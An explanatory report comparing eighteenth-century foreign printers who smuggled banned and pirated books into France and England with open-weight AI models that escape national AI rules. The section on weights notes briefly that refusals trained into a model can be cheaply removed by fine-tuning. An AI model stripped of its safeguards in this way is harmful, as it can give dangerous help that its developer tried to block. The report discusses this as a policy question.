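# Offshore presses and foreign open-weight AI models as routes around national restrictions

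## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

From the sixteenth century until the Revolution of 1789, printers in the Dutch Republic, Geneva, Neuchâtel and other places outside France produced books for French readers that were illegal to print or sell in France. Printers on the Continent also supplied England with forbidden books. In this report, an offshore press is a printer who works outside a state's jurisdiction and produces for readers inside it. The receiving state is the state whose restriction the trade gets around, and the host state is the state where the printer works.

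Both terms also apply to the much newer trade in artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some developers publish complete models on the internet, and people in other countries can download them regardless of local AI laws. The argument is that if foreign books defeated French censorship, foreign models will defeat national AI rules.

### How France controlled print

The French system rested on licensing, a rule that nobody may publish, release or export something without prior official permission. An author or bookseller submitted a manuscript to the *direction de la librairie*, the royal office for the book trade, and a royal censor read it. If the censor approved, the crown could grant a privilege, which gave the holder both political permission to print the work and a monopoly on it (Rideau, 2008, *Commentary on Diderot's Letter on the book trade (1763)*). The administration merged the two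 into one procedure, partly for efficiency.

Because of that merger, a foreign reprint could break French law even if nothing in it was objectionable. A reprint made without the consent of the holder of the publishing right is a pirated edition, whether or not the text was banned, and foreign houses made most of their money from such editions. The privileges went largely to the Paris guild of printers and booksellers. Seaward (2013), in *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789*, notes that the crown kept renewing privileges meant to expire, which confirmed the dominance of a guild it could supervise closely. The guild's monopolies, according to Rideau, kept prices high and quality low, so provincial booksellers had a commercial reason to buy abroad even when the books were neither heretical nor seditious.

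A tacit permission was official consent without a formal privilege, often given to a book that claimed to come from a foreign press. That claim was frequently a false imprint (a title page that gives an untrue place, printer or date), so "Amsterdam" on a title page is poor evidence that the book was printed there. Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who ran the royal office from 1750 to 1763, granted tacit permissions freely. Seaward cites the historian Roger Chartier's suggestion that in the later eighteenth century almost as many books appeared with informal permissions as with privileges. Birn, in *Royal Censorship of Books in Eighteenth-Century France*, presents the censors as partly protecting authors and publishers, since their consent guarded against later condemnation by the high courts, the police or the Church.

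The crown codified the basic rules for Paris in 1723 and extended the code to the whole kingdom in 1744. Provincial inspectors watched printers and booksellers. In Paris, police inspectors raided print shops, arrested dealers and confiscated stock. Foreign books could lawfully enter only through designated towns, including Marseilles, Lyon and Strasbourg, where officials inspected each crate twice, but many came in through other towns. Seaward reports that some 3,000 decrees on the print trade were issued between 1700 and 1789, many overlapping or contradictory, and that censors worked without formal directives. One censor passed the Koran because he saw no threat in it to Christian principles.

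### How England controlled print

England had a shorter and tidier system, which Parliament set out in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. A printer had to enter each work in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, and get it licensed. Judges licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed history and affairs of state, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed most of the rest. The licenser could demand and keep a second manuscript copy of a book in English, so that the printer could not change the text afterwards. Parliament also aimed to cut the trade to twenty master printers, besides those of the king and the universities, which would leave fewer shops to watch.

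Books from abroad could come in only through the port of London unless the importer held a special licence. The importer had to give the archbishop or bishop a list of the books, and nobody could open a bale until a member of the Stationers' Company and a scholar chosen by the archbishop or bishop were present to inspect it. Parliament also banned the import of English-language books printed overseas, whatever they contained, on pain of forfeiture.

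The Licensing Act 1662 was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). Liberty of the press played only a small part in that decision. The Commons complained mostly about restraint of trade and about the Stationers' monopoly on classical authors, and added that the Act "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". Licensing before publication then ended, but the courts could still punish the publication of seditious books.

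### Weights and open-weight models

The AI models discussed here consist of code, which specifies a long series of calculations, and an enormous list of numbers used in them. The developer starts with numbers that produce nonsense and adjusts them repeatedly, using very large amounts of data, until the output is good. The finished numbers are called the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing, but anyone who has them, the code and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating that work.

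A company can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Users send their requests to the company's servers, where the company can record or refuse them. It can also close an account, or change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Users can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their requests. They can also use it through a third party that hosts it, which means running the model on its own servers and selling or giving others access. "Open source" is a looser label and often a misleading one. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers who release weights frequently withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

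A developer who regrets a release can delete the file from its own page, but not the copies people have already taken. Each copy is complete, works as well as the original and can itself be copied indefinitely. The restraints inside the model are also weak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals by training the model a little further on new data (fine-tuning). The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that thousands of such versions are already in circulation. Contractual terms are weaker still. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

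### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from foreign supply runs:

1. A state restricts a product at home.
2. Producers abroad are not bound by the restriction.
3. People can bring the foreign product in.
4. Users therefore still get it.
5. The home industry loses the trade.

People usually conclude that the restriction achieves nothing and deprives the country that imposed it of an industry. Below, "foreign substitution" means the replacement of restricted domestic supply with supply from abroad.

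Anyone can check whether a restriction exists by reading the law. The remaining questions are factual, and their answers may vary by product or decade.

The claim that producers abroad are not bound is a point about enforcement rather than law. The 1662 Act forbade people to print seditious books "in the parts beyond the Seas" as well as in England, but England had no power to enforce the ban in places such as Amsterdam. French ministers faced the same problem and had their diplomats press foreign governments to act against particular printers, with some success on Seaward's account. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act puts full obligations on the developers of the most powerful open models, but the think tank CEPS (2026) observes that enforcement depends on the developer being subject to European jurisdiction, which the Act cannot guarantee.

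Whether people can bring the product in depends on cost, delay and risk. Bales of unbound sheets had to cross the border by wagon and pass inspectors whose job was to open them. A model can be sent as a file, which avoids both the wagon and the inspectors, though someone still has to find hardware that can run a large model.

I'd put most of the weight on the word "therefore".

Even when some copies cross a border, most people who want one may not get one, or may get it later, at a higher price or in a worse form. For books, the relevant questions are how many copies arrived, where, and at what price. For models, they are who can run them and how long the capability lag is, meaning the time between the best closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. A user who can download only a model that matches last year's best closed model has got round only part of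 the restriction.

The claim about lost trade also assumes that home producers would have made the sales if the law had let them. In the book trade, this assumption could easily be wrong. If a Paris bookseller lost customers to a cheap Swiss reprint of a legal book, the cause was the monopoly his privilege gave him, and more tolerant censorship would not have brought them back. Developers of open-weight models may give them away, so any loss would have to be in something else, such as hosting or paid services.

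### Three aims a restriction may have

Even if every factual step holds, it doesn't follow that the restriction is pointless. That depends on what the state wanted from it.

A state that wants to stop wide circulation can tolerate some leakage, and its restrictions should be judged by how many people get the product, how late and at what cost. Seaward argues that French officials in the 1770s and 1780s worked roughly this way. They tolerated most foreign printing and pursued a small number of titles, above all *libelles*, which slandered the royal family and other prominent people. They were often able to keep these from circulating in huge numbers. Some readers still got copies, which was tolerable if the officials' concern was public opinion.

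A state may instead want to prevent all access, in which case a single copy in the wrong hands is a failure. Few books can have called for this, even when the statutes were worded absolutely, but some AI models might. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, in areas ranging from creating new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. One such user could do a great deal of damage, so the argument from foreign supply is strongest here, provided that the foreign model has the dangerous ability.

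Protecting domestic producers is another aim, which states often mix with the others. Parliament did so openly in 1662, when it justified the ban on English books from overseas in a single sentence by the need to encourage printing, "an Art & Manufacture of this Kingdom", and the need to keep out seditious books. A licence that binds only domestic producers works against the aim of protecting them, because it burdens them but not their foreign rivals. England paired its licence with an import ban, whereas a country that licensed AI models without any control on foreign ones would have only the licence.

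### Who has drawn the comparison

Comparisons between printing and AI are common, but few concern foreign supply. A Brookings essay likens the spread of Gutenberg's press to that of open-source AI. *We are an information revolution species*, by the historian Ada Palmer (2023), treats AI as the latest in a long series of information revolutions and focuses mainly on how societies cushion the people whose work they disrupt. The nearest academic work, *Understanding technology regulation through history*, by the legal scholar Cinar (2025), draws lessons for technology regulation from the English law of printing and notes that such studies are scarce. Its findings concern how interest groups and economic power shaped the rules. A press release from his university, McGill, applies them to AI (*What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI*, 2025).

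There appears to be no scholarly literature specifically comparing banned books with foreign models. *Open Weight Contraband* (Schwab, 2026) is a short story in which Europe bans open-weight models and smugglers bring them back disguised as harmless components and lawful updates. *When Gatekeepers Panic* (Merced, 2026) is a long blog post on the newsletter amdatalakehouse by Alex Merced, who heads developer relations at the software company Dremio. It compares foreign open-weight models with the Swiss reprints of the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work that Denis Diderot edited and Louis XV banned in 1759. Publishers in Geneva, Neuchâtel and Lausanne issued cheaper editions in the 1770s, and French readers bought them. Merced concludes that French censorship moved the profits to Switzerland and "stopped nothing".

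Merced argues for open models, but his own account supports a weaker conclusion. He writes that the ban raised the price of access for a decade and a half, which a government that wanted only to limit circulation might have counted as a success. He also describes officials, including Malesherbes, who quietly protected the work while the state looked away. The *Encyclopédie* is therefore a poor test of what happens when a government seriously tries to keep a book out.

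Merced concedes that the analogy is imperfect. A book informs a reader who then acts, whereas a model can carry out tasks itself and shorten the time an attacker needs for research. He adds that anyone with a press could print a book, while only a handful of organisations can train a frontier model, so production is more feasible to control than it was for print. Merced takes this concentration as a reason to keep distribution open. It also weakens the second step of his argument, since a host state can find a few large developers much more easily than a printer in a back street of Neuchâtel.

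## How did banned books printed abroad reach readers in France and England?

The offshore press that historians know best, the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), operated openly, since local law allowed its business of reprinting French books. Three respectable men founded it in 1769 in Neuchâtel, a small principality on the Swiss side of the French border whose sovereign was the king of Prussia. *Les réseaux commerciaux d'une presse périphérique à l'aube de la Révolution* (Inderwildi, 2012) names them as Frédéric-Samuel Ostervald, a town councillor who had written a geography textbook; his son-in-law Jean-Élie Bertrand, a pastor and former head of the town's college; and the bookseller Samuel Fauche.

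The papers of the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel survive almost complete, including some 50,000 letters. No other offshore press left a comparable archive, so most of what historians know about smuggling methods comes from this one firm. It also sold a smaller share of its books to France than its reputation suggests. Burrows and Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, traced more than 400,000 copies through its accounts. A little under 37 per cent went to French clients and 39 per cent to clients in what is now Switzerland. Other Swiss houses resold many of the Swiss copies further afield, but nobody can say how many ended up in France.

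### One order, from Neuchâtel to Montpellier

The Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a Swiss publisher, rarely printed a new work unless the author paid for the printing. It asked French booksellers what was selling and reprinted that, usually in editions of about 1,000 copies. In 1770 it began printing 2,500 copies of Voltaire's *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie*, a nine-volume work that could not legally circulate in France. *What Is the History of Books?* (Darnton, 1982) follows one bookseller's order for it from start to finish.

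Gabriel Cramer of Geneva, Voltaire's regular publisher, was already printing the original edition. In April 1770 a director of the STN visited Voltaire, who promised to correct Cramer's printed sheets and send them to Neuchâtel for a rival edition. Voltaire didn't depend on income from his writing and wanted his ideas to spread, so he welcomed a second edition. When Cramer found out and protested, Voltaire withdrew his promise. The STN got the text late, with hardly any of the additions it had advertised.

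On 16 August 1770 Isaac-Pierre Rigaud, the largest bookseller in Montpellier, ordered thirty sets of a work he had not seen, although he rarely took more than six copies of any book. He could have bought them from the Geneva publisher Cramer, but the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a Swiss publisher, offered better terms.

Printers sent books as loose sheets, and the buyer had them bound. Wagoners refused bales under fifty pounds, so smaller packages had to go by coach at a much higher price. Rigaud therefore usually ordered about ten titles at once, with just enough copies of each to make up the weight. The STN could fill such mixed orders because it would swap 100 or more copies of a new edition with an allied house in Lausanne, Bern or Geneva for other books with the same total number of sheets. By 1785 its catalogue listed 750 titles.

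The STN also bartered for the most dangerous books, which it generally preferred not to print itself. Burrows and Curran found that the STN acquired 825 copies of a scandalous biography of Madame du Barry, Louis XV's last mistress, from François Grasset of Lausanne in 1776 and early 1777.

Rigaud's sheets could take two routes. The direct one went to Lyon and down the Rhône. It was fast and cheap, but officials sealed the crates at the frontier, the booksellers' guild and the royal inspector examined them in Lyon, and they were inspected again in Montpellier. The other route crossed the Alps to Turin, came down to Nice, which was not yet French, and continued to Marseilles. It kept the books off French soil until the last stage, but it was a huge detour and relied on a long chain of agents, bargemen, wagoners and ship's captains. Rigaud chose the Alpine route because he trusted his agent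 in Marseilles.

The first volumes left Neuchâtel on 9 December 1770 and arrived after March. (Darnton's article gives the year as 1771, but later events in his account rule that out.) By then other Montpellier shops were selling the first three volumes of Cramer's edition. The STN's second and third volumes arrived in July, damaged by rough handling and with heavy charges added. Worried about losing customers across southern France, the STN hired Joseph-Louis Berthoud, a marginal dealer in Lyon, who got volumes four and five past the guild's inspectors and then went bankrupt.

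In September 1771 the French government put a duty of 60 livres (the French unit of account) per hundredweight on imported books, and Rigaud stopped ordering from abroad. In December the STN's agent in Nice somehow got volume six in through the port of Sète, which was officially closed to books. The government then lowered the duty. A director of the STN went to Lyon and persuaded a more dependable dealer, J.-M. Barret, to clear the crates through the guild. The last three volumes reached Montpellier in the summer of 1772.

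That was nearly two years after the order, although much of the wait was for Voltaire and the printers, since the volumes came out in instalments. The STN's troubles accounted for the months by which it trailed Cramer. Readers in Montpellier could already buy the *Questions* in the town's main shops, without a secret contact, and Rigaud ordered another dozen sets in June 1772. The town also had an under-the-counter trade, in which one woman, known as "the students' mother", kept forbidden books under a bed until the established booksellers arranged a raid on her.

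### Permits, insurers and accomplices

Barret's work in Lyon was central to the system. Darnton (1971), in *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France*, explains the customs permit it relied on, the *acquit à caution*. Officers at the frontier issued one for each shipment of books, and nobody could then open the crates until they reached their destination. There an official of the book trade inspected the contents and endorsed the back of the permit, which the driver returned to the frontier as proof. The permit was meant to guarantee an inspection, but if the examiner was a friend, the crates could travel from the border to his warehouse without one.

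Provincial guild officials had good reason to help smugglers. They were booksellers themselves, the Paris monopoly shut them out of most legal publishing, and they bought their own stock from the same foreign houses. Officials in Lyon helped the Swiss trade, and those in Rouen helped the Dutch. An accomplice could sell the books himself or send them on for a commission. Shipments inside France were not inspected on the road, so crates bound for Paris could safely go as far as Versailles. Dealers then carried the books into the capital a few at a time. An official memorandum of the 1780s, which Inderwildi quotes, names two Versailles agents, Germond and the widow La Noue, who got permits discharged without sending the bales to either the customs or the guild.

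If an inspector might be honest, the shipper had to hide the banned books. Because the books were unbound, a packer could lay the sheets of a banned work among those of a harmless one, and an official who lifted the top of the bale would see only the harmless one. Peter Brown, in History Today's *‘A Literary Tour de France’ by Robert Darnton review*, describes bales of this kind crossing the mountain passes with *passeurs*, smugglers who sold "insurance". For a fee, they guaranteed the crossing and had to cover the loss if customs officers seized the load. The publisher could then budget for a fixed cost instead of facing an unpredictable loss.

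Inderwildi counts 142 shipping agents among the STN's correspondents, two thirds of them in Switzerland and France. The most important were at the nearest border crossing, the Meuron brothers at Saint-Sulpice, in the last Swiss valley before the border, and Jean-François Pion at Pontarlier, on the French side. The STN received 545 letters from the village of Saint-Sulpice, compared with 263 from the city of Strasbourg.

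The firm didn't always control what it shipped. Fauche left in 1772 after his partners discovered that he had slipped a libellous pamphlet into one of their shipments to sell for himself.

### What the journey cost

The best Swiss shippers quoted 13 livres 8 sous per hundredweight to carry a crate from Neuchâtel to Nice, and the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) later offered to cover 15 livres. Neither figure included the sea passage, and the quotes turned out to be far below the actual cost. Whether these prices were high relative to the cargo depends on what a hundredweight of books was worth.

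An unsigned memorandum to the French ministry, which Darnton quotes, put the Swiss price at between three quarters of a sou and one sou per printed sheet. If a ream of 500 sheets weighed about twenty pounds, a reasonable figure for ordinary printing paper, a hundredweight held some 2,500 sheets, which the Swiss sold for roughly 94 to 125 livres. The percentages in the table are rough because they rest on these assumptions.

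| Charge per hundredweight | Livres | Share of the Swiss price |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage to Nice, as quoted | 13.4 | 11–14% |
| Import duty from September 1771 | 60 | 48–64% |
| Import duty after the reduction | 26 | 21–28% |

(Darnton's 1971 article gives the reduced duty as 20 livres, his 1982 article as 26.)

The trade could bear the inconvenience of transport over the Alps, but the first duty came to about half the value of the goods. Smugglers who used accomplices in the guilds also had to pay it, because their banned books entered France disguised as legal ones. They paid no duty on sheets that porters carried unseen over the hills, so a high duty made an insurer's services more valuable.

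Higher French prices made smuggling worthwhile. According to the memorandum, a Paris publisher often couldn't make a profit even at two or three sous a sheet, or 250 to 375 livres for the same hundredweight. That left a gap of at least 125 livres to pay the smuggler, the inspector and the bookseller. The writer was pleading for Paris publishers against the Swiss and had good reason to exaggerate, but even half that gap would have covered the quoted carriage charge several times over.

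### Why the printing moved abroad

Censorship was only part of the reason authors had books printed abroad. Even a tacit permission took an author time and money to get, and it gave him no exclusive right to sell the book. If the text was bold, he might be refused even that. A printer in Neuchâtel or Amsterdam could start setting type the same week.

Another cause was the Paris guild, which owed its position to a trade war in the 1660s. Louis XIV's minister Colbert sided with Paris and in effect ruined provincial printing. In the eighteenth century the capital had thirty-six master printers and about a hundred master booksellers, and a master's place passed to his widow, son or son-in-law. Printing a clandestine edition of Voltaire put that inheritance at risk, so most masters were content with the safe yearly income from the privilege for a prayer book. Readers who wanted riskier books turned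 to suppliers elsewhere, as did provincial booksellers who could not get privileges of their own.

Paper mattered more than it would today because it made up half or more of the cost of producing a book. Darnton cites an estimate that a ream of good paper from the Auvergne, in central France, cost 11 livres in Paris and 8 in Switzerland. It was cheaper in Switzerland because, from 1771, the French crown taxed paper sold at home but let it leave the country duty free.

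There was also no international copyright. A French privilege applied only in France, so a foreign printer could reprint a successful book without its wide margins and illustrations and pay the author nothing. By the memorandum's estimate, the Paris publisher of the new *Encyclopédie méthodique* would have to charge 11 livres a volume just to cover his costs, while a Swiss pirate could sell it in Paris for 6 and make a profit of 40 to 50 per cent.

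### Pirated editions and banned texts

A single bale of books could contain both pirated editions of harmless works and texts that were banned no matter who printed them. Gilles Banderier (2020, in *Imprimeurs*) calls smuggling authorised works an offence and smuggling prohibited ones the offence squared.

Publishers listed forbidden books separately from those they sold openly. Darnton compares two catalogues from one underground house. The printed one gave the firm's name and address and offered a two-volume Bible for 6 livres and the works of the naturalist Charles Bonnet for 81. The other was handwritten and circulated in secret under the heading *livres philosophiques* ("philosophical books"), the trade's name for anything seriously forbidden. It included both Rousseau's *Social Contract* and the pornographic *Venus in the Cloister*.

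Piracy carried a financial risk that had little to do with the French police. Andrew Pettegree writes in History Today's *The Business of Books* that publishers reprinting a long set had to invest heavily in advance, and most feared that other pirates between Amsterdam and Avignon had chosen the same title. Rival editions of Voltaire and Rousseau flooded the market and left many publishers in debt.

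Some books were both banned and pirated. The Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) pirated Voltaire's *Questions*, a banned text, from Cramer, who had no French privilege, or exclusive right to publish, and could only complain to Voltaire. The STN's partners published only to make money. In 1771 they printed a clandestine edition of the *Système de la nature*, the baron d'Holbach's atheist treatise, and they also published two refutations of it. The pastors of Neuchâtel expelled Bertrand, one of the partners, from their association for printing the treatise.

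### False imprints

Books smuggled across a border often carried a false imprint, as did many that never crossed one. The most famous was that of "Pierre Marteau" of Cologne, a printer who did not exist. Dutch publishers began using the name around 1660, and others in France and Germany took it up for political satire, scandalous memoirs and attacks on Louis XIV. Cologne was a plausible address because it was a large Catholic city outside French control. The false name protected the real printer, since a French ambassador who wanted to complain would first have to identify him. It can't have fooled many readers. *Marteau* means "hammer", and after a few decades the name told buyers roughly what sort of book they were getting.

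Unlike banned books printed abroad, the last ten volumes of text of the *Encyclopédie* were printed in Paris under a foreign address. After the ban of 1759, the printer André-François Le Breton and his partners continued the work there with the tacit consent of officials. The title pages bore the date 1765 and the address of Samuel Fauche in Neuchâtel, who later helped to found the STN. Inderwildi notes that the attribution brought Fauche some renown. The false address protected both the Paris publishers and the officials, who could avoid admitting that they had allowed a banned work to be printed in the city. Even while producing these volumes, Le Breton, as head of the Paris guild, sent the government a survey of the book trade in 1764 that included a complaint about agents in Versailles who spread prohibited books.

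Spinoza's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, which argued for freedom of thought and treated the Bible as a human document, had to be disguised even in the country where it was printed. Jan Rieuwertsz published it in Amsterdam in 1670 without the author's name, and the title page gave the publisher as Henricus Künraht of Hamburg. Later issues carried the titles of unrelated works, one of them a treatise on surgery. The false imprint protected Spinoza and Rieuwertsz from the Dutch authorities. The Court of Holland banned the book in 1674. Spinoza had already asked a friend to stop a Dutch translation, which ordinary people could have read, because he expected it to lead to a ban.

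### Geneva and the Cramers

Geneva had supplied France with forbidden books since the Reformation. French Protestant printers took refuge there in the 1540s and 1550s and produced Bibles, psalters and the works of Calvin, which pedlars carried over the border. In 1551 Henry II banned all book imports from the city.

Two centuries later the brothers Gabriel and Philibert Cramer ran a different kind of business from the STN's. They printed original editions, and had the great advantage of an author nearby after Voltaire settled just outside Geneva in 1755. They also had a long-established trade with Italy and Spain, so France was only one of their markets.

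In 1759 the Cramers printed *Candide* quietly and sent stock to Paris and several foreign cities before releasing it at home, so it went on sale in many places almost simultaneously. The title page gave no printer or town and presented the book as a translation from the German of a "Doctor Ralph". By the time the authorities in Paris acted against it, copies were already in shops and other printers had begun to pirate it.

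Geneva's government also condemned *Candide*, and in 1762 it had Rousseau's *Social Contract* and *Émile* burned, although Rousseau was a citizen. The Cramers had to watch two sets of censors, but the Genevan magistrates, several of whom were their relatives or friends, cared much more about books that caused trouble in Geneva than about books shipped elsewhere.

### Amsterdam and Marc-Michel Rey

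The Dutch Republic had a weaker central government than any of its large neighbours, and printers harassed in one city could often move to another. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, French refugees brought their language, their contacts and a grievance. Dutch houses could ship by sea while their Swiss rivals paid for wagons, so the Dutch could undercut them in distant markets such as Italy. Rouen was the main port of entry for France. Inderwildi notes that Dutch production of French books fell in the later eighteenth century while the Swiss presses grew.

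Marc-Michel Rey was the main exception to that decline. Born in Geneva to a Huguenot family, he set up in Amsterdam in the 1740s and became Rousseau's principal publisher. He put his own name and address on the *Social Contract* in 1762, but published d'Holbach's *Système de la nature* in 1770 under a false London imprint and attributed it to a writer who had been dead for ten years. Rousseau signed his books and was prepared to take the consequences, whereas d'Holbach lived in Paris, where the false imprint and attribution protected him at least as much as they did Rey.

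French officials treated Rey's shipments inconsistently. While he was printing Rousseau's novel *Julie*, the proofs travelled between Amsterdam and Rousseau's house near Paris under the postal frank of Malesherbes, the head of the royal book office. A year later, the same office refused to let in Rey's bales of the *Social Contract*. French readers got that book mostly from pirates, who reprinted it within months and sent it in smaller consignments that were harder to stop.

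### The English trade

England's offshore trade began with William Tyndale's New Testament. Since 1409 the English Church had forbidden anyone to translate scripture into English without a bishop's approval, which was in effect a licensing rule. Tyndale asked the bishop of London for support, did not get it, and left for Germany in 1524. He started printing in Cologne the next year. A Catholic scholar, Johannes Cochlaeus, heard about it from the printer's workmen and alerted the city, and Tyndale fled up the Rhine with the finished sheets.

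Peter Schöffer of Worms finished printing an edition of William Tyndale's English New Testament in 1526. Historians estimate the run at 3,000 to 6,000 copies. The book was small and did not name its translator. Merchants took copies down the Rhine to Antwerp and hid them in ordinary cargo, often bales of cloth. London's cloth trade ran through Antwerp, so ships and trusted men were already in place. In London, a lawyer named Simon Fish passed copies to Robert Necton, who sold them around East Anglia. The bishop of London burned the copies he could find or buy. Meanwhile, Antwerp printers noticed the demand and pirated the Testament several times before Tyndale published his own revision there in 1534.

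The "Pilgrim Press" in Leiden was far smaller and wasn't run for profit. William Brewster, a leader of the English separatist congregation that later sent the *Mayflower* to America, worked there from 1617 to 1619 with money from Thomas Brewer. They produced perhaps twenty titles. Brewster put his name and street on a few learned works that could not give much offence, but left both off *Perth Assembly*, in which the Scottish minister David Calderwood attacked the ceremonies that James I was forcing on the Church of Scotland. In 1619 sympathisers smuggled copies into Scotland in vats, disguised as wine. James's ambassador traced the type to the press, which closed within months.

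News was harder to smuggle than books because it lost its value in a few weeks. The earliest surviving news-sheet in English came from Amsterdam in December 1620, when the map-engraver Pieter van den Keere began to issue translations of Dutch reports on the war in Germany. James I had a son-in-law in that war and did not want his subjects discussing it. Each issue was a single leaf, so it could travel with a merchant's letters on any ship to London, without the arrangements that a bale of books required. The Amsterdam sheets lasted less than a year. In September 1621 a London publisher obtained a licence to print foreign news, which did more than any seizure to bring the trade back to England, because English buyers no longer had to look abroad.

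The Amsterdam Bibles were more like the STN's pirated editions than Tyndale's Testament. By the 1630s nobody in England objected to the Bible being in English, but the King's Printer held a monopoly on printing it and charged high prices. London printers had also stopped producing the Geneva version, which many Puritans preferred for its marginal notes. Dutch printers supplied both the Geneva text and cheap copies of the King James, shipping them across the North Sea as ordinary freight to merchants who included the London bookseller Michael Sparke. In 1641 Sparke published a pamphlet, *Scintilla*, that set out how far the monopolists had raised the price of Bibles.

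Many of the Geneva Bibles carried the date 1599 and the imprint of the queen's printer in London, but were printed in Amsterdam up to forty years later. The false imprint protected the English bookseller and his customer, because a searcher had no obvious reason to seize what looked like an old, lawful London edition.

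## How much banned print got through?

No French office counted the books that foreign printers sent into the country, and the official registers don't show how many arrived. The registers of privileges cover only works that someone submitted to the censors. The lists of tacit permissions record that an official allowed a book, but not whether it appeared or in how many copies. The police let other books circulate by informal arrangement, which left no record.

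Robert Darnton, the historian who has worked most with the STN's papers, estimates that more than half the books circulating in France between 1769 and 1789 were printed abroad. He calls this a guess, and it is not based on a count. It also covers all foreign-printed books, including pirated editions of schoolbooks, sermons and travel writing whose Paris editions were legal, so it does not measure how many banned texts got in.

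### Orders for forbidden books

In his best-known study, *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, Darnton tried to isolate the banned texts. He used the STN's correspondence to choose only French booksellers who had ordered regularly from the firm over several years. He then counted their orders for books that the French authorities treated as unambiguously illegal, whoever had printed them. These booksellers ordered 28,212 copies of 457 such works, according to FBTEE's *Project design notes* (2012), the guide to a later database of the same archive.

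Because one publisher's customers might have had unusual tastes, Darnton (2012) explains in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe* that he compared the STN's orders with records of police raids on bookshops, seizures by the Paris customs and catalogues of forbidden books. The police and customs records are useful checks because officers took whatever they found, whether or not the STN stocked it.

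The most-ordered forbidden book was *L'An 2440*, a utopian novel by Louis-Sébastien Mercier. A scandalous biography of Madame du Barry came second and d'Holbach's *Système de la nature* third, followed by Mercier's *Tableau de Paris* and the abbé Raynal's history of European trade and settlement in the Indies. Voltaire led the list of authors. Historians had paid little attention to several of the other authors on it. Darnton later argued that scandalous books like the du Barry biography had worn away respect for the monarchy.

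The quantities in the sample are small, averaging about 1,400 copies a year in total and about 60 copies per title over two decades. The sample covers only selected customers of a single supplier, so it can be used to rank forbidden books against one another but not to estimate the size of the trade.

### Shipments of all books

Simon Burrows, Mark Curran and colleagues instead used the STN's account books to build the French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe database (FBTEE), which went online in 2012. It records only physical movements of books, so it excludes orders that the firm never filled. The database breaks the firm's 400,000-odd copies down into more than 70,000 transactions and about 4,000 editions, legal and illegal. It has one serious gap, from June 1787 to May 1790, for which no accounts survive.

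The database shows that most of the firm's stock was Swiss. Burrows and Curran found that about 60 per cent of the copies shipped were Neuchâtel editions, mostly from the STN's own presses, and they could identify over 75 per cent of all copies as Swiss. Paris editions made up 1 per cent. Almost a fifth of the copies were of unknown origin, many of them clandestine works whose publishers had reason to hide. After looking at who had supplied the unidentified copies, they concluded that 90 to 95 per cent of everything the firm traded was probably Swiss.

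The accounts also let researchers compare what booksellers asked for with what they got. *French Book Trade database*, a review for the British Society for Eighteenth-Century Studies (BSECS), gives three striking cases.

| Work | Copies ordered | Copies the STN shipped |
|---|---|---|
| *Thérèse philosophe*, a pornographic novel with philosophical passages | 365 | 137 |
| *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, a slanderous pamphlet of 1771 | 135 | apparently none |
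| *Les Amours de Charlot et de Toinette*, a pamphlet against Marie-Antoinette | 6 | none |

*Thérèse philosophe* was fifteenth on Darnton's list of best-sellers. The STN acquired 100 copies in 1775 and took thirteen years to sell them.

### The dispute over the Neuchâtel records

Curran (2013), in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, calls the STN's order books "an unreliable gauge of general French demand". Darnton had treated the firm as a fair sample of the trade because it swapped books with other publishers and boasted that it could supply anything of importance. Curran replies that it swapped overwhelmingly with other Swiss houses. For example, printers further north published most of d'Holbach's attacks on religion, and few copies seem to have reached French-speaking Switzerland. A customer called Desbordes reminded the STN of its boasts and asked for two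 of these works, but the firm handled neither until after 1775, when Genevan editions appeared.

Experienced booksellers mostly ordered from the STN's catalogues, so their orders partly reflect what the STN was offering. A Dutch firm's order books might have produced a different list. Some orders reflect only rumour. In *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, Burrows found requests for two pamphlets against Marie-Antoinette that nobody ever wrote.

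Darnton replies that adding up every shipment is more misleading. Most of the STN's customers placed one or two trial orders and then went back to a supplier nearer home, so a few copies sent to a distant city don't indicate what people read there. The accounts show fourteen copies of *Candide* going to Russia and none to Spain or Portugal, where Cramer of Geneva probably sold many.

The top title on the database's overall best-seller list, at 16,787 copies, is a 72-page pamphlet about a Genevan court case, which one of the parties paid the STN to print. The STN had printed all ten titles on the Paris list, and none is by Voltaire or Rousseau. Darnton adds that many buyers were wholesalers. Pierre Gosse of The Hague, for example, sold most of his books in France and England, but the database counts them as Dutch sales. France's recorded share of the STN's books is therefore probably too low.

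Each side is largely right about the weakness of the other's figures. Orders are the better evidence for *Le Gazetier cuirassé*. The STN sold no copies before the Revolution, but the pamphlet came from London and, as BSECS notes, the number of copies in libraries today suggests that it circulated widely. Shipments alone would also suggest that hardly anyone wanted Rousseau's *Social Contract*, since the STN sold just fourteen separate copies, but it sold several thousand sets or part-sets of his collected works. For the pamphlets against the queen, however, the orders are misleading and the accounts are closer to the truth.

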